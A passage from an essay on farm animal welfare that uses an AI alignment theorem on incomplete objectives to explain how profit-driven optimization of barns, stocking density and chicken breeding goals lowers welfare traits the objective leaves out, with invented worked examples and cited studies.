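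On this view, people who say that welfare pays and people who say that it costs may be describing different parts of the same curve, with treating footrot in the part where welfare pays. McInerney (2016), in *In what sense does animal welfare have an economic value?*, wrote that improving welfare has an inevitable economic cost, which is plausible for a farm that has already made every improvement that pays. Farms often haven't, and the Farm Animal Welfare Committee pointed to lack of knowledge and competing demands on farmers' time and money. Some of the improvements Dawkins describes are therefore still available even on intensive farms.

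McInerney infers that if nobody cared about welfare, the rational choice would be to farm as close to the point of collapse as is prudent. A shed run close to that point can lose thousands of birds when a fan fails on a hot day, so a careful farmer keeps a safety margin, which also benefits the animals. Better monitoring could reduce the margin she needs. If a controller can predict trouble an hour ahead, it can be profitable to run the shed closer to collapse than would once have been prudent.

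The curve also implies that, if each gain in productivity reduces welfare more than the last, the first reforms would improve welfare a lot for a small loss of output. But McInerney calls the curve a conceptual framework and did not derive it from data. Because it uses one number for welfare and one for productivity, it cannot show which part of an animal's life the farm gives up.

### Why an omitted value can fall to its minimum

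A theorem from research on AI alignment addresses that gap. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a person, the principal, who cares about several features of the world and gives a robot an objective that contains only some of them. They make these assumptions:

- More of each feature is better for the principal.
- Every feature draws on a shared limit, so raising any one of them leaves less for the others.
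- Each feature has a minimum below which it cannot go.
- The objective rewards more of every feature it includes and ignores the rest.

Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its minimum in that state.

To prove this, suppose the robot has settled while one omitted feature is still above its minimum. The robot could lower that feature slightly, which would free some capacity because every feature draws on the shared limit. It could then use that capacity to raise a feature that the objective includes. The new state would be within the limit and score higher, so the earlier state was not the best available and the robot could not have settled there. The robot can therefore settle only where every omitted feature is at its minimum.

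Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say this result is not surprising, and the final state may not even be bad for the principal, since losing the omitted features may be worth it if they matter little. A second theorem gives the conditions for serious harm. Roughly, if no achievable gain in other features can make up for an unlimited loss in one, then optimizing any incomplete objective can make the principal arbitrarily badly off, provided the omitted feature can fall far enough.

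Neither proof assumes that the robot is malicious or even indifferent. The robot needs no information about the omitted feature, because the capacity it takes from that feature is useful elsewhere.

#### An invented barn

The paper illustrates the model with a website that must divide its users' attention among four aims. The same arithmetic works for an invented barn with four scores: growth A, feed efficiency B, pain-free walking C and room to move D. Zero is the lowest score possible in the barn, and the shared limit is

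A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

If all four scores matter equally, the best state gives each a 5, for a total of 20. An optimizer that maximizes only growth plus feed efficiency (A + B) sets those two at 7.07 each and walking and room at zero. This raises A + B from 10 to 14.1 but lowers the total from 20 to 14.1.

Walking ability usually affects profit somewhat, because very lame birds eat less and the processor may reject them. The table shows the result when a unit of walking ability earns a given amount and a unit of growth or feed efficiency earns 1.

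| Earned per unit of walking | Growth | Feed efficiency | Walking | Room | Total of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 0.2 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 1.40 | 0 | 15.4 |
| 0.5 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 0 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 5.77 | 5.77 | 5.77 | 0 | 17.3 |

With earnings of 0.2, walking recovers to 1.4, still far below the 5 it would have if everyone's interests counted equally. Room stays at zero in every row because it earns nothing, so an objective that is good for one part of an animal's life may not be good for the others.

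The second row also illustrates McInerney's point about first steps. Raising walking from zero to 1.4 lowers growth and feed efficiency together by only about 1%. Raising room by the same amount would lower them just as little, but room doesn't count toward the objective, so the optimizer doesn't raise it. Because the limit squares each score, the first units of any score use little capacity. If the limit were a plain sum, A + B + C + D ≤ 20, the optimizer would leave walking at zero even with earnings of 0.2, because the same capacity would always earn five times as much in growth.

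The effect on the birds also depends on where the barn starts. A badly run barn might begin with growth and feed efficiency at 2 each and walking and room at 5 each, for a total of 14, with some capacity unused. An optimizer that uses the spare capacity first can raise growth and feed efficiency to 5 without harming the birds, which brings the total to 20. If it continues, it takes capacity from walking and room, and the total falls to 14.1. A trial that ended halfway would show improvement on every measure the farm keeps and no harm to the birds.

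#### Where the assumptions fail on farms

The theorem assumes that all features compete for the same limited capacity, which is often false on farms. For example, cooling an overheated poultry shed improves both the birds' comfort and their growth. Making the birds less comfortable would free no capacity for growth, so the step the proof depends on would fail.

To include this in the invented barn, suppose birds must walk to the feeder in order to grow, so that growth can be at most twice the walking score. Walking still adds nothing to A + B directly, but an optimizer that maximizes A + B now settles at growth 5.96, feed efficiency 7.45, walking 2.98 and room zero. Because growth needs walking, walking falls from 5 to about 3 instead of to its minimum, and any more of it would lower A + B. Even in this strongest case for profit, profit protects only the welfare that production needs, and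 any further welfare has to compete with everything else.

The theorem also assumes an optimizer that can change every feature and has time to finish optimizing. Most farm software can change only some features. A ventilation controller cannot reduce the birds' space, and the Danish controller that learned from each flock changed temperatures by half a degree at a time. The company that chooses the breed, the feed, the number of birds and the slaughter age is much closer to the robot in the model, even if it makes some of those choices with a spreadsheet.

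The Farm Animal Welfare Committee concluded that most farmers are not simply profit maximizers, and listed pride in the farm and concern for the animals among their other motives. A farmer who dislikes seeing birds limp cares about their ability to walk apart from its effect on profit. Her dislike protects the birds more when she still makes more of the decisions herself.

### When an alarm is worth answering

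The same reasoning applies to a single alert. Someone has to decide how likely an illness must be before a person goes to look. If money is the only consideration, the rule is to act when

probability of illness × loss that acting would avoid > cost of checking and treating

Dividing the cost by the avoidable loss gives the lowest probability at which acting pays. The figures below are invented.

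| Alert | Cost of acting | Avoidable loss | Act above a probability of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly lame dairy cow | £10 | £200 | 5% |
| Mildly lame dairy cow | £10 | £15 | 67% |
| One lame broiler | £1 | £0.50 | never |
| Bird flu in a broiler shed | £200 | £100,000 | 0.2% |

A farmer who followed this rule would respond to a possible case of flu that was almost certainly a false alarm, but would ignore a lame chicken even if the camera detected the lameness with certainty. The calculation doesn't include how much lameness hurts, or whether it hurts a chicken less than a cow. A lame cow gets help because she is worth more money, and only once her limp is costly or nearly certain, so a mild but painful condition can last for weeks. The Farm Animal Welfare Committee noted that veterinary fees for one animal can exceed its value.

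For broilers the calculation can be worse than the table suggests, because acting on a very lame bird usually means killing it and losing the sale. The avoidable loss can then be negative, in which case leaving the bird in pain is more profitable.

The result changes when an alert covers a group of animals. Wet litter burns birds' feet, and an alert for it concerns the whole shed. If a £20 visit could save one penny per bird in a flock of 40,000, the avoidable loss is £400, so the visit breaks even when the alert has a 5% chance of being right. A farmer seeking profit can therefore protect chickens' feet fairly well by managing the litter, even when treating one chicken would never be profitable.

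Companies can also make this choice through the detector's settings. In *The dangers of AI farming*, the philosophers Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch point out that users can raise a system's sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, if they accept more false alarms, or lower it to get fewer. A company can set the sensitivity high for bird flu and low for ailments that cost it little. Their example is fractures of the keel, a hen's large breastbone. If treating these fractures is unprofitable, a company could turn the sensitivity down, treat only the worst cases and still truthfully tell the public that a state-of-the-art system monitors for keel fractures.

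Making a detector less sensitive is sometimes reasonable. False alarms take up workers' time, and a worker who has answered fifty of them may ignore a real one. To tell a sensible setting from one that merely saves money, an outsider needs to know how many cases the system misses and how much those cases harm the hens. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch want companies to publish what their systems detect and how the companies respond.

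Farmers' purchases roughly fit the rule. *Twelve Threats of Precision Livestock Farming (PLF) for Animal Welfare* (Tuyttens, Molento and Benaissa, 2022) cites a survey of Italian farms in which 48.6% automatically detected when cows were ready for insemination, while 0.2% automatically monitored them for problems with walking. Lameness in cows is expensive, so money alone might have led to a smaller gap. Weak evidence that the technology works may be part of the reason. Berckmans reports a camera method that correctly classified 91% of lame cows, but the data came from 223 videos of 90 animals, and Tuyttens and colleagues found that only 14% of the welfare systems on sale for dairy cows had been independently validated. They also suggest that farmers generally believe their animals' welfare is already adequate, and that some may fear inspection if they collect more data. Farms can therefore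 miss welfare improvements that would be profitable, so profit protects animals less than it could.

### More birds in the same shed

Crowding is the clearest case in which welfare and profit conflict. A shed costs nearly the same whether it holds 30,000 birds or 40,000, and Dawkins cites research showing that financial returns rise with stocking density, the number or weight of birds per unit of floor area. At higher densities, more birds also become lame, bruised and scratched.

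This can happen even when crowding makes every bird less productive. Let n be the number of birds, m the margin on each after feed, chicks and other costs that depend on the number of birds, and F the fixed cost of the building for one batch. Then

profit per batch = n × m − F

The margin m falls as n rises, because crowded birds grow less and more of them die. Adding one more bird still raises profit if its own margin is larger than the total reduction in margin on the others. In a shed of 30,000 birds with a margin of 40p each, the extra bird raises profit unless it reduces the margin on every other bird by more than about a thousandth of a penny. The table uses an invented shed of 2,400 square metres with a fixed cost of £8,000 a batch.

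| | 30,000 birds | 40,000 birds | 48,000 birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds per square metre | 12.5 | 16.7 | 20 |
| Margin per bird | 40p | 34p | 27p |
| Profit per batch | £4,000 | £5,600 | £4,960 |
| Share walking badly | 10% | 15% | 22% |
| Number walking badly | 3,000 | 6,000 | 10,560 |

Going from 30,000 birds to 40,000 cuts the margin on each bird by 15% but raises total profit by 40%. It also doubles the number of birds that walk badly. Profit does limit crowding, since the company earns less at 48,000 birds than at 40,000, but by then the density is well above the level at which each bird grows best. McInerney's curve measures output per animal and leaves out the number of animals, so a reader might expect a farm to stop adding birds as soon as each bird's productivity dropped.

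The Farm Animal Welfare Committee noted that giving animals more space often improves their growth and feed efficiency without improving the return on the building. A measure such as the efficiency factor, which rewards the average bird's performance, would therefore favour more space than is most profitable.

The harm from a given stocking density depends on the conditions in the shed. Dawkins and two colleagues reported in 2004 that housing conditions influenced chicken welfare more than density did. A crowded shed with dry litter and clean air may be better for birds than a roomier one with wet litter and ammonia. This is encouraging for designers of climate controllers, which can improve the air and litter, but it also gives companies a reason to use the controllers to fit in more birds.

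### Technology that makes crowding affordable

The American philosopher Bernard Rollin thought earlier technology had already done this. *AI can help animal advocacy more than it can help industrial*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts his argument. On traditional farms, animals that did badly also produced badly, so farmers had to look after them. Antibiotics and air-changing systems loosened this connection because they let animals survive and produce in conditions that would once have killed them. Rollin called such tools technological "sanders" because they work like sanding square pegs to fit round holes.

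A helpful device could have this effect in the invented shed. Suppose a new climate controller cuts the share of birds walking badly by a quarter at every density and raises the margins to 41p, 37p and 33p. If the company keeps 40,000 birds, its profit rises from £5,600 to £6,800, and the number walking badly falls from 6,000 to 4,500. But 48,000 birds would now bring in £7,840, so the company has a reason to add 8,000 more. Then 7,920 birds walk badly, which is 16.5% of the flock, up from 15%. The birds end up worse off, even though the controller helps them at every density, because it also makes a higher density the most profitable.

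This depends on the company being free to add birds. Under a binding legal density limit, it would have to stay at 40,000 birds, and they would keep the benefit. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch note that the European Union has such limits, while the United States has no federal limit.

The forum post argues that AI will not repeat the history that worried Rollin. It says breeding, feed and controlled housing have already achieved most of the possible gains in productivity, and intensive farms can save little more space. One worker may be responsible for thousands of animals, so a system that detects illness could help them a great deal. Wladimir Alonso, who defended the post in the comments, argued that AI would be good for these animals, other things being equal.

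The disagreement is largely about whether other conditions will stay the same as disease falls. In his replies to Alonso, the campaigner Sam Tucker argued that producers may use lower disease rates to justify higher densities, as he says they did with antibiotics. Neither side offered figures on how densities changed after farms adopted monitoring. Such figures would be the most useful evidence, especially from places where no law limits density.

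Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch see a related risk in the choice between cages and barns. Workers who inspect broilers in stacked cages have to climb to the top tier in air that smells of ammonia, so automatic monitoring saves more labour there than in an open barn. It could improve the lives of caged birds but also help cages to displace barns. Suppose caged birds have a welfare score of 2, barn birds have a score of 6, and 30% of birds are in cages, for an average of 4.8. If monitoring raises the score in cages to 3 but the share of caged birds grows to 70%, the average falls to 3.9, even though welfare has improved in cages and stayed the same in barns.

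How fast cages would spread is uncertain. Dawkins also warns that outdoor systems expose birds to predators and bad weather and are not automatically better than good indoor ones. The welfare measures that farmers choose may also bias comparisons between systems. Tuyttens and colleagues argue that if farmers define welfare mainly as physical health, which sensors can monitor, they will favour restrictive housing that depends on human control rather than housing that gives animals more choice.

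### Who bears the loss

In the usual reading of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, the person who wrote the objective suffers from the omission. They begin with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved because his food did too. He would have revised the wish at the first meal if he could. The paper proposes a similar remedy, in which the person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and changes the robot's objective as the omitted features fall. In the model, this works even if the robot behaves in the worst way its objective allows.

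That remedy works only if the operator wants the omitted features back. In the invented barn, the operator's result, A + B, improves by 41%. If the operator values only growth and feed efficiency, the objective is complete by the paper's definition, and the robot is doing what the operator wants. More frequent reviews would only confirm that it is working. The birds bear the loss and have no way to change the objective.

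Animal welfare is rarely completely separate from profit. Deaths, rejected carcasses and unhappy customers cost the operator money, and many farmers are distressed by suffering even when it costs them nothing. The people who set the targets may be further from that suffering. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch worry that company managers will set a shed's conditions remotely and leave farmers to implement them.

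In McInerney's account of the economy, an animal's wellbeing counts only as far as people care about it, because people make the choices. If he is right, any correction has to come from someone who cares about the harm and can influence the company, such as a farmer, customer, voter or engineer. That person also has to know about the harm, and a company that has turned down its keel-fracture detector has less information to give them.

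## Evidence from breeding animals for production

Learning controllers have run in a few barns for a few flocks, which is too short a time to show how optimizing an objective affects the interests it omits. Companies have selected chickens for growth for much longer, using explicit numerical criteria since the middle of the twentieth century. Their record is evidence about optimization rather than about AI, because breeders did most of this work without AI. They use AI only in modern genomic prediction, in which a statistical model estimates an animal's genetic merit from its DNA, and many programmes still use fairly simple linear models for that.

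Breeding also affects more birds than barn control does, because a breeding company changes the body of every bird it sells, whereas a ventilation controller affects only one shed. Knowles, Kestin and colleagues (2008) noted in *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* that most of the world's broilers came from two international breeders.

### Breeding goals and selection indexes

The objective of a breeding programme is its breeding goal, a weighted sum of traits:

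goal = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + aₙgₙ

Each g is an animal's genetic merit for one trait, such as growth or feed use. Each a is the value the breeder puts on one more unit of that trait, usually the money it would earn. An omitted trait has a weight of zero.

Breeders cannot observe genetic merit directly. A heavy chicken may have good genes, or it may have had a good place at the feeder. They therefore measure the animals and their relatives, and rank the candidates by a selection index:

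index = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₘxₘ

The x's are measurements, and the breeder chooses the b's so that the index follows the goal as closely as possible. The solution is b = P⁻¹Ga, where P records how the measurements vary together, G records how the measurements vary with the genetic merits, and a is the list of values in the goal. The breeder can therefore include a measurement in the index because it predicts something valuable, even if the breeder doesn't value the thing measured.

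Selection for one trait usually moves others too. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, give two reasons. One gene may affect several traits, or the genes for two traits may lie so close together on a chromosome that animals inherit them together. The genetic correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures the net result. When a breeder selects for trait 1, trait 2 changes in each generation by

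correlated response = i × h₁ × h₂ × r × σ₂

Here i is how far the chosen parents exceed the average for trait 1, in standard deviations. h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities, and a trait's heritability is the share of its variation that comes from genetic differences. r is the genetic correlation between the traits, and σ₂ is the standard deviation of trait 2. The formula has no term for what the breeder wants for trait 2.

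Suppose, with invented figures, that a breeder keeps the heaviest 20% of birds, so i = 1.4. Weight has a heritability of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 200 g. Gait, scored from 0 (normal) to 5 (unable to stand), has a heritability of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 1. The genetic correlation is 0.25, so genes that increase weight tend slightly to worsen gait. Each generation, weight then rises by 1.4 × 0.36 × 200 = 101 g, and the gait score rises by 1.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.084. If those figures held for ten generations, the birds would be about a kilogram heavier and their gait score would be 0.84 points worse.

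The breeder might not notice this genetic link between weight and gait. Birds that fall ill are often both light and lame, and enough of them can mask the link, so that weight and gait look unrelated. Rauw and colleagues warn that the correlation observed among animals does not show the direction or size of the genetic correlation.

Suppose the breeder begins to record gait in a flock where growth and gait look unrelated, and calculates the best index for each of several goals. The goals differ in how much growth the breeder would give up to improve gait by one point.

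| Value of one gait point | Growth per generation | Gait score per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 102 g | 0.12 worse |
| 50 g of growth | 102 g | 0.10 worse |
| 214 g of growth | 88 g | no change |
| 400 g of growth | 56 g | 0.11 better |

In the first row, where walking has no value, the best index gives a bad gait a small *positive* weight, because a limp is a sign that the bird carries genes for growth. Gait then worsens faster than when nobody recorded it (0.12 instead of 0.084), for little more than a gram of extra growth. No sensible breeder would choose lame birds on purpose, but software that solved for the best index would do so unless someone stopped it. A better sensor can therefore harm animals if what it measures has no value in the breeding goal.

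In the second row, gait has instrumental weight. If lameness costs the farm the equivalent of 50 g of growth, the index includes that cost, but gait still gets worse. To hold gait steady, the breeder has to value it at about four times what it is worth to the farm, and gives up 13% of the progress in growth.

### What selection did to chickens

The University of Alberta keeps two strains of meat chicken without selective breeding, one since 1957 and the other since 1978. Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised 180 chicks of each alongside 180 Ross 308 broilers from 2005. All three strains had the same feed and plenty of room, with no more than about four birds per square metre. After 56 days, the 1957 birds weighed 905 g on average, the 1978 birds 1,808 g and the 2005 birds 4,202 g. Up to day 42, the 1957 birds ate 2.88 kg of feed per kilogram of growth, the 1978 birds 1.90 kg and the 2005 birds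 1.67 kg.

Later papers often overstate the results. *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition* repeats the original summary, that growth rose by over 400% and the feed conversion ratio halved. But weight at 56 days rose by 364%, and the ratio at 42 days fell by 42%. Even the 42% fall somewhat overstates the improvement in how efficiently the birds used their feed, because the 1957 birds wasted a lot of it.

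The three strains shared their housing and feed, so the gap in growth is overwhelmingly genetic. The 2005 birds needed 9.4 g of feed for each gram of breast meat, against 28.2 g in the 1957 strain. They also stood with their legs further apart and their heads drawn back, probably to balance their larger breasts. The researchers weighed, photographed and dissected the birds but did not score how they walked, so the experiment shows how well selection met breeders' aims but gives little evidence about harm to the birds.

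Rauw and colleagues drew on more than 100 references for evidence that selecting animals for production can harm them. In one comparison, 9.7% of commercial broilers from 1991 died within 42 days, compared with 2.2% of a strain dating from 1957. Tibial dyschondroplasia, a defect in which cartilage at the top of the shin bone fails to harden properly, affected 47.5% of the commercial birds and 1.2% of the older strain. The two strains did not descend from the same population, so selection may not account for the whole difference. In a natural outbreak of the bacterial disease erysipelas, 11.8% of turkeys selected for weight died, compared with 1.6% of an unselected line.

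The choice of production trait also mattered. One researcher compared broilers selected for high weight with broilers selected for low feed conversion. Severe dyschondroplasia affected 28% of males in the heavy line and 3% in the efficient line, and mortality was 7.4% and 2.0%, respectively. Feed conversion is still not a safe goal, because other work in the review found frequent heart failure in fast-growing broilers that used little feed for their growth. Their hearts and lungs may not supply enough oxygen for their muscle.

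### Why traits outside the goal decline

Rauw and colleagues explain these effects by how an animal divides its resources among its needs. Energy that goes into muscle or milk isn't available for fighting infection, moving about or coping with heat. Breeders select animals that put more into the product. Natural selection would have removed animals that put too little into everything else, but a farm shelters and feeds them. Rauw and colleagues conclude that the traits missing from the breeding goal will probably be the first to lose resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on omitted values, published more than two decades later, rests on much the same argument.

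The theory also predicts that two traits can improve together while resources are plentiful and begin to compete only when resources run short. Dairy records fit this prediction. Data from before 1970 show little or no link between a cow's milk yield and her fertility, but researchers reported a conflict more often after 1975, when yields were higher. *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield on the welfare of dairy cows* adds that better feeding can ease the conflict, but only until resources run short again.

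Outside poultry the evidence is less consistent. In a 20-year American experiment, ten cows from a line selected for milk took 217 days after calving to conceive, while ten from an ordinary line took 74. That sample is very small, and an experiment with 625 cows found no significant difference between its lines in how that interval changed over the years. Boars selected for lean growth had weak hind legs more often than unselected boars (41.5% against 28.1%), but the effect in young females was smaller. Most genetic studies linked higher milk yield to more udder infections, but one linked it to fewer. Rauw and colleagues suggest that chickens show the clearest damage because breeders selected them hardest, for almost a single trait, over many short generations. Their review set out to gather undesirable effects, and they accept that selection probably has desirable ones too.

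None of these traits has fallen to its minimum. A broiler has to stay alive until slaughter and its parents have to reproduce, so the breeding goal depends on some health and fertility even where it doesn't include them. But breeders can sometimes remove that dependence. Male turkeys became so heavy that they injured the hens' backs during mating, which might have forced breeders to stop selecting for weight, but they switched to artificial insemination and continued.

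### Hunger in the parents of broilers

Selection for growth also changed the birds' appetite. Researchers took hens from two lines, one selected for high weight and the other for low weight, and damaged the part of the brain that regulates eating. The light hens became obese, as expected, but the heavy hens did not. This suggests that selection had already impaired whatever normally limits their eating. In a second experiment, researchers could force-feed newly hatched chicks from the light line far more than the chicks chose to eat, while chicks from the heavy line were already eating as much as they could hold.

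A broiler with this appetite eats freely and goes to slaughter at about six weeks. Its parents carry the same genes but have to live much longer. *The effect of feed and water provision strategies on broiler breeder pullet performance* gives their lifespan as 60 to 70 weeks. If they ate as much as they wanted, many would become obese, develop leg and heart disease and breed poorly, so farms restrict their feed. According to *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm*, which compares turkeys with chickens, young broiler parents get as little as 20 to 25% of what they would eat freely. Some farms feed them only on alternate days.

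Feed restriction eases after the early months, but *Effect of Qualitative Feed Restriction in Broiler Breeder Pullets on Stress* reports that it lasts for the birds' whole lives apart from the first week and causes chronic hunger and frustration. The birds' behaviour in *Measuring Motivation for Appetitive Behaviour* supports this, as those on restricted rations crossed a water barrier to search through wood shavings that contained no food. The UK alone keeps about 7.5 million broiler parents at any time.

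The parent birds are few compared with their offspring, since one hen produces about 120 chicks a year. But a parent lives roughly nine times as long as a broiler, so counting birds understates how much time chickens spend hungry.

Restricting the parents' feed lowers feed use and produces more chicks, so over a wide range the farm earns more when they are hungry. Letting them eat freely would replace hunger with disease. Farms can add fibre to the ration so that the birds eat a larger volume for the same energy, which *Impact of feeding a high fiber diet and roughage on stress* describes as a way to make them feel fuller. That may help, but the birds still could not safely eat as much as they want.

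*Welfare of broilers on farm* (Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues, 2023), an opinion for the European Food Safety Authority, says that fast growth makes the restriction necessary but recommends that farms avoid it. Farms can do so only if the breed changes, and the opinion recommends slower-growing or more robust birds.

In this case breeders know about the side effect, since breeding companies supply the growth curves that farms use to set the parents' rations. *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition* reports that feed restriction has become more severe as the birds' growth potential has risen, and that the parents' body fat has fallen by about half in 30 years.

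### What happened when the goals changed

Dairy breeding shows that a harmful trend can be reversed. Rauw and colleagues report that the average Dutch cow produced 4,029 kg of milk per lactation in 1950 and 7,220 kg in 1996. Fertility fell during the same period. According to a textbook on Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch agricultural education site, the problem became apparent around 2000, and breeders then shifted much of their attention from milk to health and reproduction.

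The Nordic countries, helped by national disease records, added fertility and health to their breeding indexes decades before the main American index added the pregnancy rate of a bull's daughters in 2003. The genetic decline in the fertility of American Holsteins then levelled off and began to reverse. Farms also changed how they timed insemination, so better genes do not explain every improvement in conception. Still, selection could improve fertility once the index gave it weight, even though fertility has low heritability and conflicts with milk yield.

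A faster reversal came when breeders changed whose performance they counted. They had usually judged each hen by her own eggs, which can favour a hen that does well at her neighbours' expense. In an invented example with two cages of four hens, every hen in the first cage lays 250 eggs, while in the second a bully lays 280 and her three stressed companions lay 200 each. A breeder who selects the best individual layer picks the bully, even though her cage produces 880 eggs and the other produces 1,000.

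Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, housed each family of hens together and kept or rejected the whole family based on the group's performance. In the second generation, 68% of the selected hens died within a year. By the sixth, 8.8% did, close to the 9.1% among unselected hens caged alone. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. Eggs per hen placed in the cages rose from 91 to 237.

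The starting mortality of 68% is extremely high, so a flock with fewer deaths would have had less to gain. The unselected hens in the experiment lived alone, so it doesn't show how unselected hens in group cages would have fared over the same years. Still, the change is large enough that luck is an unlikely explanation. Muir suggests that the selected hens no longer needed their beaks trimmed, a painful operation that limits the damage from pecking. But they still lived in cages, and their better survival there doesn't show whether they had what they wanted.

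#### Traits that pay and traits for the animal

Both reversals made money, because a cow that fails to conceive eventually stops giving milk and a hen that dies stops laying. The breeders had left out, or measured badly, something farmers wanted, so correcting the breeding goal helped both the farms and the animals.

Commercial egg breeding has changed in the same way. *Efficiency of genomic selection in an established commercial layer breeding program* lists a programme's traits, including deaths among hens kept singly and in groups, and feather quality in group cages. These traits matter to hens and also to farmers, since a hen that has lost her feathers eats more to keep warm.

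A trait's presence in the goal therefore doesn't show why the breeder included it, but the size of its weight can. In the invented flock, a breeder who valued a gait point at 50 g counted only the cost of lameness, while one who valued it at 214 g gave up growth for the birds' sake. An outsider who knew both the weight and the cost of lameness could tell the two breeders apart.

It is hard to find evidence in this record that breeding goals weighted any trait above its economic value. Rauw and colleagues proposed a broader goal, in which animals would have long productive lives without signs of disturbed welfare and breeders would accept slower gains in production. But their reasons mostly concerned people. They warned that side effects of selection would increase public opposition, that veterinary and replacement costs would rise, and that a change in breeding goals might take five to ten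 years to have an effect on farms.

#### Genomic prediction

Genomic selection, which spread in animal breeding from around 2010, makes each of these choices more powerful. Breeders train a model on animals with both DNA records and measured traits, then use it to estimate the merit of young animals from their DNA alone. For example, they no longer have to wait for a bull's daughters to calve before judging his genes for fertility.

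Rauw and colleagues predicted in 1998 that DNA techniques would speed up both production gains and harmful side effects. The textbook on Groen Kennisnet is more hopeful, stating that genomic selection makes it easier to improve traits in balance. Both can be right because the effect depends on the breeding goal. Genomic selection helps most with traits that are expensive to measure or appear late in life, including many health traits. But it does not add weight to a trait that the goal omits, and predicting growth more accurately also increases the correlated response in every trait linked to growth.

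### Genes or housing

Breeding companies reply that criticism based on older birds is out of date. Aviagen, which breeds the Ross 308, says it has for decades selected for leg health and survival as well as growth. There is good technical reason to believe that breeding goals have broadened. Early geneticists had limited computing power and concentrated on traits that were easy to measure and strongly inherited, but those limits have gone. The Poultry Site's *Growth, Efficiency and Yield of Commercial Broilers from 1957, 1978 and 2005* summarizes work by Zuidhof and colleagues, who credited the industry with a high level of diligence and "comprehensive balanced selection programs" but expected problems with birds' skeletons, immune systems and breeding stock to challenge companies for the foreseeable future.

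The breeders also have a point about housing. Knowles and colleagues sent trained vets to 176 British flocks belonging to five companies, which together produced over half the country's broilers. The vets scored the walking of about 51,000 birds, mostly within about three days of slaughter. Weighted for flock size, 27.6% scored 3 or worse, the level at which studies with painkillers suggest birds can be in pain, and 3.3% could hardly walk. Farms had already killed some of the lamest birds, and two other large companies declined to take part, so the national figure may have been higher.

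But the share of birds that scored 3 or worse on the first visit varied widely, from 8.5% at one company to between 22.7 and 29.7% at the other four. Nearly all these birds came from the same two breeders. In the researchers' model, switching a flock entirely from one breed to the other would improve its average gait score by 0.24 points. The table shows how large a change in management would be associated with the same improvement.

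| Change | Amount that goes with a 0.24-point improvement |
|---|---|
| Earlier slaughter | 5 days |
| More darkness each day | 3 hours |
| Lower stocking density | 18.5 kg per square metre |

The difference in average gait score between the best company and the others was 0.34 to 0.50 of a point, more than the effect of changing breed. Differences in slaughter age may explain part of this gap. The study was a survey, so farms that gave their birds more darkness may also have differed in ways that the vets did not record. Still, good management seems to make a large difference to the gait of birds with similar genes.

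Genes may still matter a lot. Both breeds in the survey had been intensely selected for fast growth, so comparing them cannot show what that selection did to either. Several of the helpful practices also seem to work by slowing growth. Birds eat less in the dark or when their feed pellets have crumbled to dust, and they digest whole wheat more slowly. Farmers who use these methods are partly counteracting the effects of breeding for fast growth. Knowles and colleagues described the main risk factors as those associated with the rate of growth.

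More recent findings are consistent with both causes. *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death*, a Danish study, found leg disorders in more than 10% of the broilers that died or that farmers killed, with no significant difference between types of production. This contradicts earlier work linking fast growth to leg disorders, but the study examined only dead birds, so it doesn't show how many living ones limped. Similar percentages can also hide different numbers of affected birds. If 4% of one flock died and 2% of another flock of the same size, and a tenth of the dead birds in each had leg disorders, the first flock would have lost twice as many birds with leg disorders. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* similarly says that the evidence does not prove that rapid growth inevitably causes heart failure.

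In 2023, Nielsen and colleagues still listed selection for fast growth among the major hazards to broilers, along with crowding, poor litter, heat and badly managed light. They recommended that broilers grow by no more than 50 g a day, while *In pursuit of a better broiler* reports that conventional strains grow by more than 60 g. Estimates also suggest that fast-growing birds spend more time in pain than slower-growing birds, though these rest on more assumptions. Breeding companies could best respond with gait scores for their current birds and for slower-growing birds kept in the same sheds on ordinary farms. Scores from their own breeding flocks would be less convincing, because those birds usually live in cleaner and better-managed buildings.

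Lameness depends on both housing and genes, so a well-run farm can avoid much of the harm even with fast-growing birds. Genes matter far more for hunger in the parent birds, because better housing doesn't change how much they can safely eat.

The remedy, breeding slower-growing chickens, is expensive. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits in broiler chickens* calculates that a bird that took 56 days to reach 2.2 kg would need 27% more feed energy than today's bird, which takes 34 or 35. If feed makes up 65 to 70% of the cost of chicken, and feed costs rise in proportion to feed energy, that adds about 18% to the cost, not counting the expense of keeping birds in the shed for the extra weeks. Pushing growth to its apparent biological limit would bring slaughter forward by only 1.2 days and save 8% of the feed energy. Breeders therefore have little left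 to gain from faster growth, but a company whose objective counts only money will still prefer the fast-growing bird unless buyers pay for the slower one or the law requires it.

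## Limits and prices that protect animals from outside the objective

A chicken company whose only objective is profit may still raise fewer birds, or slower-growing ones, if outsiders change the rules or prices it faces. Rules forbid some outcomes, while prices leave every outcome open but make harm expensive or welfare profitable. Neither gives welfare any direct weight in the company's objective.

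### Why optimizers settle on their limits

In the invented barn, an optimizer that maximized growth plus feed efficiency reduced walking and room to zero. Suppose a law requires walking and room to score at least 3 each. Meeting that minimum uses 3² + 3² = 18 of the 100 units of capacity. The optimizer splits the remaining 82 equally between growth and feed efficiency, so each scores √41, or about 6.4.

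| Legal minimum | Growth | Feed efficiency | Walking | Room | Total of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Room at least 3 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0 | 3 | 16.5 |
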